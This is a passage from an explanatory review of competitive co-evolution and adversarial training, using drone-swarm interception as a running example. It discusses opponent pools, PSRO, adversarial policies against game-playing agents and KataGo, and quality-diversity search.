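| Plain | None | None | None | No lasting progress |

The plain version's robots kept adapting to their current opponents, but they did no better against old opponents than against new ones, so meeting 80 opponents at once was not enough to produce lasting progress.

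The standard version also illustrates the Red Queen problem. Its predators improved a great deal, but so did the prey. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only about 0.25 against prey of their own generation.

Simione and Nolfi judged global progress by how well each generation did against opponents from generation 150,000 of the same run. They also matched robots from different versions. Predators and prey from the standard version both did significantly better against opponents from the other two versions than against opponents from their own. Adding an obstacle to the arena did not change the overall pattern, so the check on general ability seems to have mattered more than a richer environment. But each contest was between one predator and one prey, and a swarm may have many more ways to regress.

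The later comparison, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, reports more favourable results for archives. It ran four methods, including a hall of fame and a revised version of Simione and Nolfi's algorithm, ten times each in the same kind of arena. All four made global progress in the long run, but only the revised algorithm improved consistently in every phase. When the champions from all the runs played each other, the revised algorithm's predators averaged 0.57 and the hall of fame's averaged 0.28. It doesn't show how much the archive contributed, because all four methods used a newer optimiser that retains some influence from earlier opponents, and the comparison included no version without an archive or a final check.

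Some of the best robots still had odd weaknesses. One champion predator was effective against most prey, but when a particular prey moved back and forth, the predator spun harmlessly on the spot.

### Whether the chase helps training

Some researchers regard the oscillation as useful. *Co-Evolving Complexity* describes a possible sequence in which the attacker first sends units down both edges of the board, so the defenders learn to spread out. The attacker then sends a tough unit to shield a dangerous one in the same lane, and the defenders learn to focus their fire there. The paper argues that this cycle prevents forgetting, because the attacker can exploit the gap left by any defence the defenders abandon.

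Spreading out and focusing pull the defenders in opposite directions, so such a cycle is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. After 500 games of training, flanking appeared in 94% of games, tandem attacks in 98%, spreading in 93% and focusing in 81%. These figures show that the final teams used all four tactics, often in the same game, but not that the tactics alternated during training. The published curve of survival times is an illustration, not data from a particular run, and the study didn't test teams from different stages of training against each other.

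The numbers may even be evidence of improvement rather than a cycle. A defence that spreads out against flanking and focuses against tandem attacks within one game combines two responses in one tactic. Blue cannot do this in the opening table, because it must commit to a deployment before it sees the attack.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the chase can help. The experiments used Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, a large language model repeatedly rewrote programs to find one that could beat the champions of previous rounds. The researchers varied how many past champions each new program faced, and ran the process from 96 different starting programs.

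A cycle here means that program a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. Lengthening the history of opponents from one champion to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Part of the drop may reflect slower change, since a new champion makes less difference to a long list of opponents than to a short one.

The researchers also tested each champion against 317 programs written by people. The share that it beat or tied with rose over the rounds for every length of history, including a history of one, where programs faced only the latest champion. Those programs went through many cycles but still got better against unfamiliar opponents. In Balduzzi and colleagues' division, they gained skill while the cyclic part continued. Programs evolved against one fixed human-written opponent beat or tied with only 27.9% of human-written programs on average.

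A chase can also make a controller lose abilities that its opponent never tests. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two wind turbines, one behind the other. A learned controller turns the turbines slightly so that the front one's wake, the slower air behind it, reduces the rear one's output less. The opponent falsifies the sensor readings. In what the researchers call an arms race, each new controller or opponent trained only against the latest version of the other.

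Some of the controllers became unable to run the turbines in normal conditions, when nobody was interfering with the sensors. False readings did more damage than true ones, so the opponent had little reason to leave the sensors alone, and the controllers got no practice without interference. Controllers trained against a pool of all earlier opponents and ordinary sensor noise did best in normal conditions for most of the experiment, but they too lost this ability after the eighth round. A swarm trained against a Red side that always attacks could likewise become worse at its ordinary mission, so a cross-play table should include a column with no enemy.

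Yet the arms race also produced the best controller in the study. Under the worst attack in the final comparison, it generated 7.9% more power than turbines that didn't steer their wakes, while a controller trained only on ordinary sensor noise generated 39% less. The researchers chose this controller, the seventh in its series, because it had the best average result against all the opponents from the arms race. They then compared it with the best controllers from the other training methods. They caution that results vary greatly between training runs, so the ranking of the methods may not be reliable. The case for saving every generation is stronger, because the last controller in a cycling search isn't necessarily the best.

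### Whether the chase helps measurement

A search can train Blue well and still give misleading figures for its performance. In the opening table, an analyst who stops after Blue's move reports an interception rate of 0.8, and one who stops after Red's move reports 0.2. The average over the whole chase is 0.5. Blue could guarantee that rate by mixing its tactics, but any single tactic guarantees far less.

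As in the frigate study, the scores after Red's moves are the useful ones. Plotted alone, they form a flat line at 0.2, which makes the lack of progress obvious. Real searches find only approximate best responses, so these scores are comparable only if Red gets the same search effort each time. When both sides adapt at once, none of the scores comes from a search against a fixed Blue, so the analyst has to freeze Blue and run a separate search for Red's best response.

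The chase helps measurement in one way, by producing a varied set of opponents. After one full cycle, the program has saved all three Red attacks, so playing any Blue tactic against them reveals its worst-case score of 0.2. A search stuck in the mediocre stable state would have saved only the massed attack, against which a concentrated Blue scores 0.8.

The saved opponents are most useful if the analyst keeps all of them, because Red also loses skills during training. Quick and colleagues tested their opponents against a hand-built expert controller that had not been part of the training. In both the arms race and the pool, the later opponents did less damage to this controller than the first ones had. Testing it only against the final opponent would have overestimated its robustness.

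## Overfitting to one opponent and training against many

The later opponents in the wind-turbine arms race did less damage to an unfamiliar controller, which is a common sign of overfitting. A tactic overfits to an opponent when its success depends on details that other opponents do not share.

Either side can overfit. A Blue swarm that has only faced attackers from the north may learn to leave the south unguarded. A Red attacker that has only faced one patrol may rely on that patrol's timing, as the evolved route through the anchorage may have done.

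Red's overfitting is harmless when the tester only wants to know whether a particular Blue has a weakness. It is a problem when the tester reuses that Red to judge a repaired Blue or another swarm, since Red may fail only because the new Blue is different. Blue's overfitting is more serious because Blue's designers cannot choose which enemy it will meet.

The usual check is to compare Blue's payoff against its training opponents with its payoff against held-out ones. A drop may mean that Blue overfit or that the held-out opponents are stronger. Suppose Blue stops 90% of the attackers it trained against and 40% of a held-out group. If a second Blue that trained against the held-out group also stops 40% of it, those attackers are probably harder to stop. If the second Blue stops 85%, the drop comes from the first Blue's training.

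### Wrestlers and laser tag

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to compete in games such as sumo, where each wrestler tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. After very long training, the policies were good against particular types of opponent but not against others, such as opponents trained from a different random seed. The seed sets the random numbers used in training, so two runs with the same rules, bodies and learning algorithm can produce wrestlers that fight differently.

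The team tried training against older copies of the opponent as well as the newest. Humanoid wrestlers that had met only the newest opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Wrestlers won 63% when their training opponents came from the latest half of the training history, and 35% when they came from the whole history. Four-legged "ants" did best with the whole history, winning 50%, compared with 34% for ants that had met only the newest opponent. The researchers suggest that an untrained humanoid provides little practice because it falls over within a few steps, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still hard to beat.

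Old copies all come from the same run, so they may behave alike. Bansal and colleagues therefore also trained three policies together, each meeting current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately. For ants, the two methods did about equally well, perhaps because ants from different runs behave much alike, and adding opponents to a pool helps only if they do something new.

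Agents can overfit to teammates too. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a measure called joint-policy correlation, which compares how agents score with partners or opponents from their own training run and with those from other runs. If a pair scores 20 together but its members average 8 with partners from other runs, the loss is (20 − 8)/20 = 60%.

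The researchers tested agents in small grid worlds, including a game of laser tag in which each agent saw only part of the map. They found severe overfitting, which worsened as the agents saw less. This is probably because an agent must guess what unseen agents are doing, and a guess learned from one partner may be wrong for another. Drones in a swarm also see only part of the scene, so an engineer who replaces some of them with drones from another training run should test the mixed swarm, even if both sets perform well separately.

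### A benchmark enemy without orders

Much of the research on learned teams uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in StarCraft II. *SMACv2* (2022) describes a setup in which each friendly unit has its own agent, with a limited view and no explicit communication with the others. Some battles give the enemy more units, and others require a particular trick, such as blocking a narrow corridor against a much larger force.

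SMAC's creators described the enemy as the game's built-in AI at its "very difficult" level. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted this because the enemy units behaved so simply. They took three of the battles, kept the random seed fixed and changed the difficulty level. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and randomly acting agents earned the same rewards to at least ten decimal places. The team then removed the AI player from the game, and the enemy's behaviour and the rewards still did not change.

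They concluded that the AI had never given the enemy units any orders. The units' only order came from a short script in each map, which told them to advance towards a point and attack anything they met on the way. So researchers had been comparing learning algorithms by how well they beat one simple script.

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that enemy units following that script got stuck after reaching their destination. Learned teams exploited this flaw by hiding until the enemies were stuck, then destroying them one at a time. The teams won without learning to fight an enemy that keeps looking for them.

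Deng and colleagues then varied the enemy's behaviour in a battle of ten marines against eleven. One enemy always shot at the nearest marine and another at the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO, two standard methods for training teams, reached perfect or nearly perfect win rates against either enemy alone. When the enemy picked one of the two rules at random before each battle, the win rates fell to 36.88% for QMIX and 39.38% for MAPPO.

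A wounded marine should step back when the enemy shoots at the nearest marine, but when the enemy shoots at the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward and draw fire while the others attack. A team facing both kinds of enemy must first work out which one it has met. This makes the task harder, so the drop does not measure overfitting. These teams had also trained for only two million steps.

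A second experiment tests overfitting more directly. The researchers built SMAC-HARD, a benchmark in which the enemy chooses at random among several scripts written with the help of a large language model. They trained teams against the original enemy for ten million steps, then tested them against the new scripts. In 12 of 23 battles, none of the four learning methods won at all. The table compares QMIX teams trained against the original enemy with QMIX teams trained against the new scripts.

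| Battle | Win rate after training on the original enemy | Win rate after training on the new scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 0% | 68% |
| 25 marines against 25 | 0% | 78% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 53% | 34% |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 0% | 0% |

In the first three battles, QMIX could learn to beat the new scripts, but training on the original one had not taught it to. In the battle with two marines, the original zealot turned on whichever marine was attacking it, so the marines took turns attacking and kept it running back and forth. The new zealot sticks to one target, and no method beat it even after training against it, so the zero in the middle column is weak evidence of overfitting.

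The stalkers are the most interesting exception. They shoot from a distance and can outrun zealots, so they can repeatedly shoot and retreat. A more careless attack is enough to beat three zealots, but the stalkers have to retreat properly to beat five. Three of the four methods did better against the new scripts in the five-zealot battle than in the three-zealot one. Training against a single demanding opponent can apparently produce a tactic that also works against others.

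### The same battle against 189 enemies

The new scripts differ from the original enemy in many ways at once. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) varied the enemy more systematically in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Using SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC, they kept the battles themselves the same and combined 63 enemy strategies with three starting distances between the teams, for 189 configurations.

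The researchers trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and tested them on held-out ones. Each figure in the table is an average over five battles, with eight training runs per battle. LEICA is their own method.

| Training configurations | Held-out configurations | MAPPO, seen | MAPPO, unseen | LEICA, seen | LEICA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
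| 30 | 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

Training on more configurations did not close the gap between seen and unseen enemies. But the rows use different held-out enemies, and those in the lower rows may be harder. Every team also trained for ten million steps, so a team with three configurations had about 3.3 million steps for each, while a team with thirty had about 330,000. A fair test of whether variety helps would give teams with larger pools more training.

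Kim and colleagues gave MAPPO a network that summarises the battle so far, to help the team recognise which enemy it was facing. With ten training configurations, this raised its win rate against unseen enemies from 19.7% to 27.0%, still far below LEICA's 55.1%. MAPPO trained against worst-case disturbances to the agents' actions did worse than ordinary MAPPO, perhaps because a small disturbance to an action is very different from a new strategy.

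LEICA adds a reward for influencing the enemy. During training, it learns to predict the enemy's next moves from the state of the battle. It then identifies which features under Blue's control, such as the positions of its units, most affect those moves and Blue's expected result, and rewards agents for changing those features. Removing this reward from one version of LEICA cut its win rate against unseen enemies from 56.5% to 28.1%. The enemies reacted to Blue but did not learn, so the results do not show how LEICA would fare against a Red that adapted to it.

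*SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-HARD by using frozen copies of trained teams as opponents, so the opponents' behaviour need not follow hand-written rules.

### Choosing opponents from a pool

An opponent pool can hold old copies of Red, scripted attackers, or Reds from other training runs. The simplest rule is to draw each opponent with equal probability, as in training against a hall of fame. With this rule, much of Blue's training may be wasted on opponents it already beats every time.

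Prioritised sampling draws difficult opponents more often. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, track how often the current policy fails against each of the K stored opponents, and draw opponent i with probability

pᵢ = 0.9 × fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K) + 0.1/K

where fᵢ is the recent failure rate against it. Suppose Blue fails against three stored Reds 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. It then meets them in about 12%, 30% and 57% of episodes. The last term guarantees every opponent a small share, so Blue keeps meeting attacks it has already learned to stop and is less likely to forget how.

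A tester can concentrate training further by squaring the failure rates, as Gavin and Bronz (2026) do in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With the same three Reds and no minimum share, the probabilities become 2%, 20% and 78%. This gives Blue more practice where it is weakest, but it could waste training on a Red that no Blue can beat.

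### Three nets against one intruder

In Gavin and Bronz's simulation, three Blue quadcopters, each carrying a rigid round net, had ten seconds to catch one equally agile Red quadcopter. Both sides' networks controlled thrust and rotation directly. One side trained until it performed well enough against the other side's whole pool of stored copies. The program then stored a copy of it and switched to training the other side. Half of the episodes used the latest opponent, and half used one drawn from the pool by prioritised sampling.

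The researchers also trained some versions of both sides against a single scripted opponent and others against only the latest opponent. They then played the versions against each other for 10,000 episodes per pairing. The table gives the share of episodes in which Blue caught Red without crashing.

| Blue trained against | Scripted Red | Red trained on a script | Red trained on the latest Blue | Red trained on a pool |
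|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted Red | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| The latest Red | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| A pool of Reds | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The Blue trained against a scripted Red caught that Red in 65.2% of episodes but caught the strongest Red in only 3.5%. In 84% of the episodes against the strongest Red, a Blue drone crashed while the intruder flew on. The Blue trained against a pool of Reds did well against every Red, including two from other training methods.

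The pool-trained Blue also caught the scripted Red more often than the Blue trained only against that Red, so overfitting does not explain the whole table. If overfitting were the only difference, the Blue trained only against the scripted Red should have won that comparison. Facing agile opponents probably also taught the pool-trained Blue to fly better. The 88.4% in the last column needs some caution because that Blue and that Red had trained against earlier versions of each other.

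Red also overfitted. After training against one scripted team of pursuers, it escaped that team in 93.9% of episodes. A second scripted team, which steered more like a guided missile while avoiding walls and teammates, caught the same Red in 47.0% of episodes, and Red lasted the full ten seconds in only 11.7%. The second team was harder to escape, but it caught the pool-trained Red in only 20.0% of episodes, so much of the first Red's poor performance against it came from narrow training.

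All the Reds shared one restriction, and this cross-play could not test how much Blue relied on it. Blue could use an arena 32 metres square, but the rules penalised Red for approaching the edges of a smaller, 12-metre-square space in the middle. The Blue drones learned to push Red towards this invisible boundary and wait for Red to turn back. A real intruder would have no reason to turn back there. Blue may have overfitted to the rules of the arena, and testing it against more Reds that obey the same rules would not reveal this.

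### When the latest opponent was enough

Tang and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for pools. In their game, a pursuing drone, Blue, tries to keep an evading drone, Red, within three metres and inside a 60-degree field of view. The score is the share of time Blue succeeds, so Blue is trained to raise it and Red to lower it. The researchers compared training against the latest opponent, uniform sampling and prioritised sampling, giving each side the same amount of practice under all three methods.

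Training against the latest opponent produced clear signs of overfitting. In two training runs, Blue's score against its current training partner rose from 0.160 at the start to 0.909 and 0.793 at the end. Meanwhile, Blue got worse at following an older opponent, a frozen copy of Red from a third of the way through training. Its score against that copy fell from 0.728 to 0.536 in one run and from 0.712 to 0.427 in the other.

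Red declined too. A simple scripted pursuer kept the early Red in view 4% of the time and the final Red 12.3%. It kept Reds trained against pools of opponents in view only 6.1% of the time when training sampled opponents uniformly, and 5.3% when it used prioritised sampling.

But when the researchers played the final policies from all three methods against each other, training against the latest opponent gave the best average result for both pursuers and evaders. Prioritised sampling was better than uniform sampling for pursuers, but neither was consistently better for evaders. Each method had only two training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

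Two differences between the drone studies may explain their disagreement. Gavin and Bronz reserved half of all episodes for the latest opponent. In their pool methods, Tang and colleagues drew every opponent from stored copies, so the newest copy could get a much smaller share of the practice. With a fixed training budget, more practice against old opponents leaves less for strong ones. The tasks also differed, since one study had three pursuers catch a drone and the other had one pursuer keep a drone in view. An experiment that varied only the latest opponent's share would help settle the question.

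The choice of scripted opponent also affects whether a test can distinguish between methods. The learned pursuers scored 0.849, 0.830 and 0.869 against a held-out scripted evader, too close to rank the three methods. The script set the evader's speed at only 0.5 metres per second, slow enough for all three to follow, while a learned evader from the study often flew several times faster.

Tang and colleagues also flew one pair of policies on real quadcopters, with a motion-capture system tracking their positions. All ten flights ended without a crash. Blue kept Red in view 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% in matching simulations. This is good evidence that the policies work on real drones under those conditions. However, the two policies had trained together, so the flights did not test either one against an unfamiliar opponent.

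### Leagues and opponents that specialise

A pool of old copies contains only the opponents that ordinary training happened to produce. A league adds opponents trained for a specific purpose. In the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, the main players practised against a wide range of opponents, while "exploiters" trained to find the main players' weaknesses. Frozen copies of the exploiters then joined the pool.

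An exploiter may overfit badly and lose to everyone except its target, but this is acceptable because its purpose is to reveal a weakness that the main player can then fix. The main player keeps playing against old exploiters, so it has to fix the new weakness without reopening earlier ones. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, describes AlphaStar as a notable success of algorithms inspired by policy-space response oracles, which choose the mix of opponents mathematically.

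### Calculating the mix

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, in 2017. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, exactly or approximately. The method works as follows:

1. Give each side one starting tactic.
2. Simulate every pairing of the stored tactics and put the payoffs in a table.
3. Calculate a mix of stored tactics for each side.
4. Train a new tactic for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mix.
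5. Add the new tactics to the table and repeat from step 2, stopping when neither side finds an improvement.

The type of search depends on how step 3 calculates the mix. If each side always responds to the other's latest tactic, the search cycles as it did in the opening table. Equal weights on all past tactics give fictitious play. If each side uses its best mix for the current table and the responses are exact, the method is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003. Co-evolution researchers developed a similar archive, the Nash memory, in the same year.

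Linear programming finds Blue's best mix. If Blue has stored tactics b₁ to b_m and uses them with probabilities p₁ to p_m, the programme is:

maximise g, subject to

p₁u(b₁, r) + p₂u(b₂, r) + … + p_m u(b_m, r) ≥ g for every stored Red tactic r,

where the probabilities add up to 1 and none is negative. The number g is the payoff that the mix guarantees against the stored Reds. A new Red tactic adds a condition, so it can only lower g or leave it unchanged. A new Blue tactic adds an option, so it can only raise g or leave it unchanged. Red solves the same problem from the other side.

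### PSRO on the opening table

Suppose Blue starts with concentrating and Red with massing. Blue's interception rate is 0.8, and concentrating is already its best response. Red's best response is to split, which lowers the rate to 0.2. Blue then adds spreading out, so each side has two tactics.

If Blue concentrates with probability p and spreads with probability 1 − p, it stops 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) of a massed attack and 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) of a split one. Both rates equal 0.6 when p = 1/3. No other mix guarantees a higher rate against the two attacks in the table.

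Decoys are not in the table yet. Against them, this mix stops only (1/3) × 0.5 + (2/3) × 0.2 = 0.3. Red's search finds decoys and adds them to the table. Blue's best mix is now to concentrate two thirds of the time and spread one third, which guarantees 0.4.

At this point, Red's best mix is to split one third of the time and use decoys two thirds of the time. Holding a reserve scores (1/3) × 0.5 + (2/3) × 0.8 = 0.7 against that mix, so Blue adds the reserve. Once each side has all three tactics, the best mix uses each tactic equally often and guarantees a score of 0.5. Neither side can improve on this, so the search stops.

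| Blue's stored tactics | Red's stored tactics | Apparent guarantee | True worst case of Blue's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | Mass | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Concentrate | Mass, split | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concentrate, spread | Mass, split | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Concentrate, spread | Mass, split, decoys | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three | All three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The apparent guarantee rises and falls because it depends on which tactics each side has found so far. The 0.6 figure overstated Blue's robustness, since decoys would have halved the interception rate. The 0.4 figure was accurate for Blue's mix at the time, but Blue could do better with a tactic it had not yet found.

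PSRO can overfit too. Red's mix in the fourth row never uses a massed attack, so a learner training against that mix would get no practice at stopping one. The reserve scores 0.7 in training but stops only 20% of a massed attack. In this example, the next calculation corrects the problem by mixing the reserve with the other tactics. In a large game, a new tactic that works against more opponents would be a better addition. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored tactic a minimum probability, so that each new tactic is also trained against opponents outside the calculated mix.

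### What survives when the responses are learned

The double oracle algorithm must eventually stop in a game with a finite number of tactics, because each round adds at least one new tactic or ends the search. If the best responses are exact, no tactic outside the table can help either side once the algorithm stops, so Blue's apparent guarantee is the true value of the game.

The proof does not guarantee a quick result, because the search may have to find every tactic, as it did in the opening table, and even a crude drone can have about a trillion. PSRO saves work when a good mix needs only a small share of the possible tactics. Filling in the payoff table also takes many simulations. If each side has 20 tactics and gains one more, the program must simulate 41 new pairings, or 4,100 engagements at 100 runs each.

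Learned responses weaken the guarantee further. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO still converges in finite games, given enough rounds, if it always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. But a reinforcement learner with limited training may repeatedly miss the same attack, and a drone that can choose any turn rate doesn't have a finite list of tactics. Noise in the payoffs can also distort the calculated mix.

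For these reasons, a learned Red gives only a lower bound on Blue's exploitability. When neither side finds a better response, the survey calls the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, a term from earlier work by Oliehoek and colleagues. It means that a search with the available resources failed to disprove that the mixes were an equilibrium. Jiang's UC-PSRO, which trains drone swarms this way, also relies on learned responses.

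In the worked example, if Red's learner failed to discover decoys, the search would stop with two tactics on each side and report the false guarantee of 0.6. Blue would not add a tactic either, because holding a reserve scores only 0.3 against Red's mix at that point.

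## Narrow exploits and the search for many different attacks

An ordinary search for Red attacks tends to find the same kind repeatedly, which limits the variety of the opponent pool.

### Why one score leads back to one weakness

Suppose decoys beat a Blue swarm 95% of the time, an attack from two sides beats it 90% of the time, and a slow approach at low altitude beats it 85% of the time. An evolutionary algorithm that maximises Red's win rate copies the highest scorers, so after enough generations nearly the whole population uses decoys and the other two attacks disappear. Reinforcement learning narrows in a similar way, since a policy that already wins 95% of the time gains little by trying anything else. Repeating the search with a new random seed may help, but if decoys are also the easiest attack to find, ten searches could return ten decoy attacks.

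The engineer then has to repair Blue. Suppose Blue falls for decoys because each interceptor chases the nearest enemy, and the search happened to find an attack with a single decoy from the north. The engineer could change that rule or make Blue ignore a lone drone from the north. Either repair stops the recorded attack, but the second leaves Blue open to a decoy from the east. If Blue is a neural network trained against the recorded attack, it may learn either repair, and its score against that attack doesn't show which. Repairs can also conflict, as two did in Adaptive Swarm.

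### Winning by lying on the ground

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from adversarial policies, which are Red policies that train against one frozen Blue and win by making it play badly, without playing well themselves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the simulated wrestlers and other bodies that Bansal and colleagues had trained. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The team froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training.

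The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normally trained one.

Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. To find the cause, the team hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical value. The blind runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but it lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time, compared with 47% for a runner that could see. The adversarial blocker won by exploiting the runner's observations of its opponent, which normally helped the runner.

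The attack worked better against some victims and with some bodies than others. In sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less often than normal opponents did. The attack was also much less successful with four-legged bodies, which have fewer joints for the victim to observe.

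Gleave and colleagues then repaired the runner by training it against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But the repaired runner forgot how to get past the normal blocker. Training against both blockers reduced the forgetting, although the normal one still won 57% of the time, up from 48% before the repair. When they repeated the search, they found new blockers that beat both repaired runners at least as often as the original adversarial blocker had beaten the unrepaired one. The new blockers also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, so the repair had at least forced Red to obstruct the runner physically.

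### Beating superhuman Go programs

Those humanoids were not especially skilled, so a much stronger player might not have had these weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

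The team trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not read its weights. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary soon learned to get KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then pass as well. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

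Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But when the team searched again for attacks on the patched program, they found a completely different one. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

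| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% |
| 1 million | No | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly didn't solve the problem. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

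A system that does well against ordinary opponents is therefore not necessarily robust. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A drone swarm could likewise win every exercise against capable opponents and still lose to an unusual tactic.

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs. An exploit can beat its target and still be weak against everyone else, which matters when a tester decides which Reds to keep. This adversary would rank near the bottom of a tournament scored by average results, so a tester who kept only the top ten would discard the opponent most dangerous to KataGo.

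Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The strategy was general, and a person could understand it and adapt it to other programs.

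### Trying to close the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. The original adversary's results got steadily worse, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 visits. After more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

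Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developers' method of training on selected positions, which had by then run for longer. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training an adversary. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network instead combines information from small neighbouring areas, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

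| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, to December 2023 | Trap that begins with a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Stretched ring | 512 | 81% |
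| Nine alternating rounds | Stretched ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence in the table failed against at least one new attack. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the programs differ in strength and in how much they searched.

The nine-round defence is a form of co-evolution, and its results illustrate the difference between historical and global progress. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so cross-play between generations would have made the defence look successful. But the stretched ring came from a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final defended program. The defence did make the attack harder, since this adversary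 won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

All these attacks used rings except the trap with the two stones. A person would find the variants much alike and easy to avoid. The network learned to stop one variant without learning what the variants had in common, like the swarm that learns to ignore a decoy from the north. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent that plays as it does, but their experiments did not isolate that cause.

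In the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence to stop known ones. The researchers suggest that a large enough collection of different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that methods such as policy-space response oracles might find those attacks automatically, but they did not test either idea.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found weaknesses in self-play under another kind of attack, in which the attacker disables some of the moves available to agents that have learned small games, mostly simplified poker. Choosing which moves to disable was 2.2 times as effective as disabling them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. For a drone, such an attack would be closer to interference with its controls than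 to an enemy's manoeuvres.

### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Quality-diversity search is a way to avoid collecting ten versions of the same attack. It makes each attack compete only with others that behave similarly. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced one of the simplest versions, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Applied to attacks on a swarm, it would work like this:

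1. Choose some features that describe an attack, and divide their ranges into cells. For example, Red may attack from one to four directions and use a small, medium or large share of its drones as decoys, which makes 12 cells.
2. Simulate some random attacks and store each in the cell that matches what it did.
3. Pick a stored attack at random, change it slightly and simulate the result.
4. Store the new attack if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the attack already there. Otherwise discard it.
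5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Suppose the cell for attacks from two directions with few decoys holds an attack that wins 60% of the time, and the search finds a new attack of that kind that wins 70%. The new attack replaces the old one, even though a decoy attack in another cell wins 95%. Keeping weaker attacks can also help the search find strong ones, because a poor attack from two directions may need only one more change to become a good attack from three.

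Researchers usually judge the result by its coverage, the share of cells filled, and its QD-score, the sum of the scores of all stored attacks. Both measures depend on the chosen features. If the engineer had chosen speed and altitude instead, every cell could contain a decoy attack that exploits the same rule.

### Searching for a football team's mistakes

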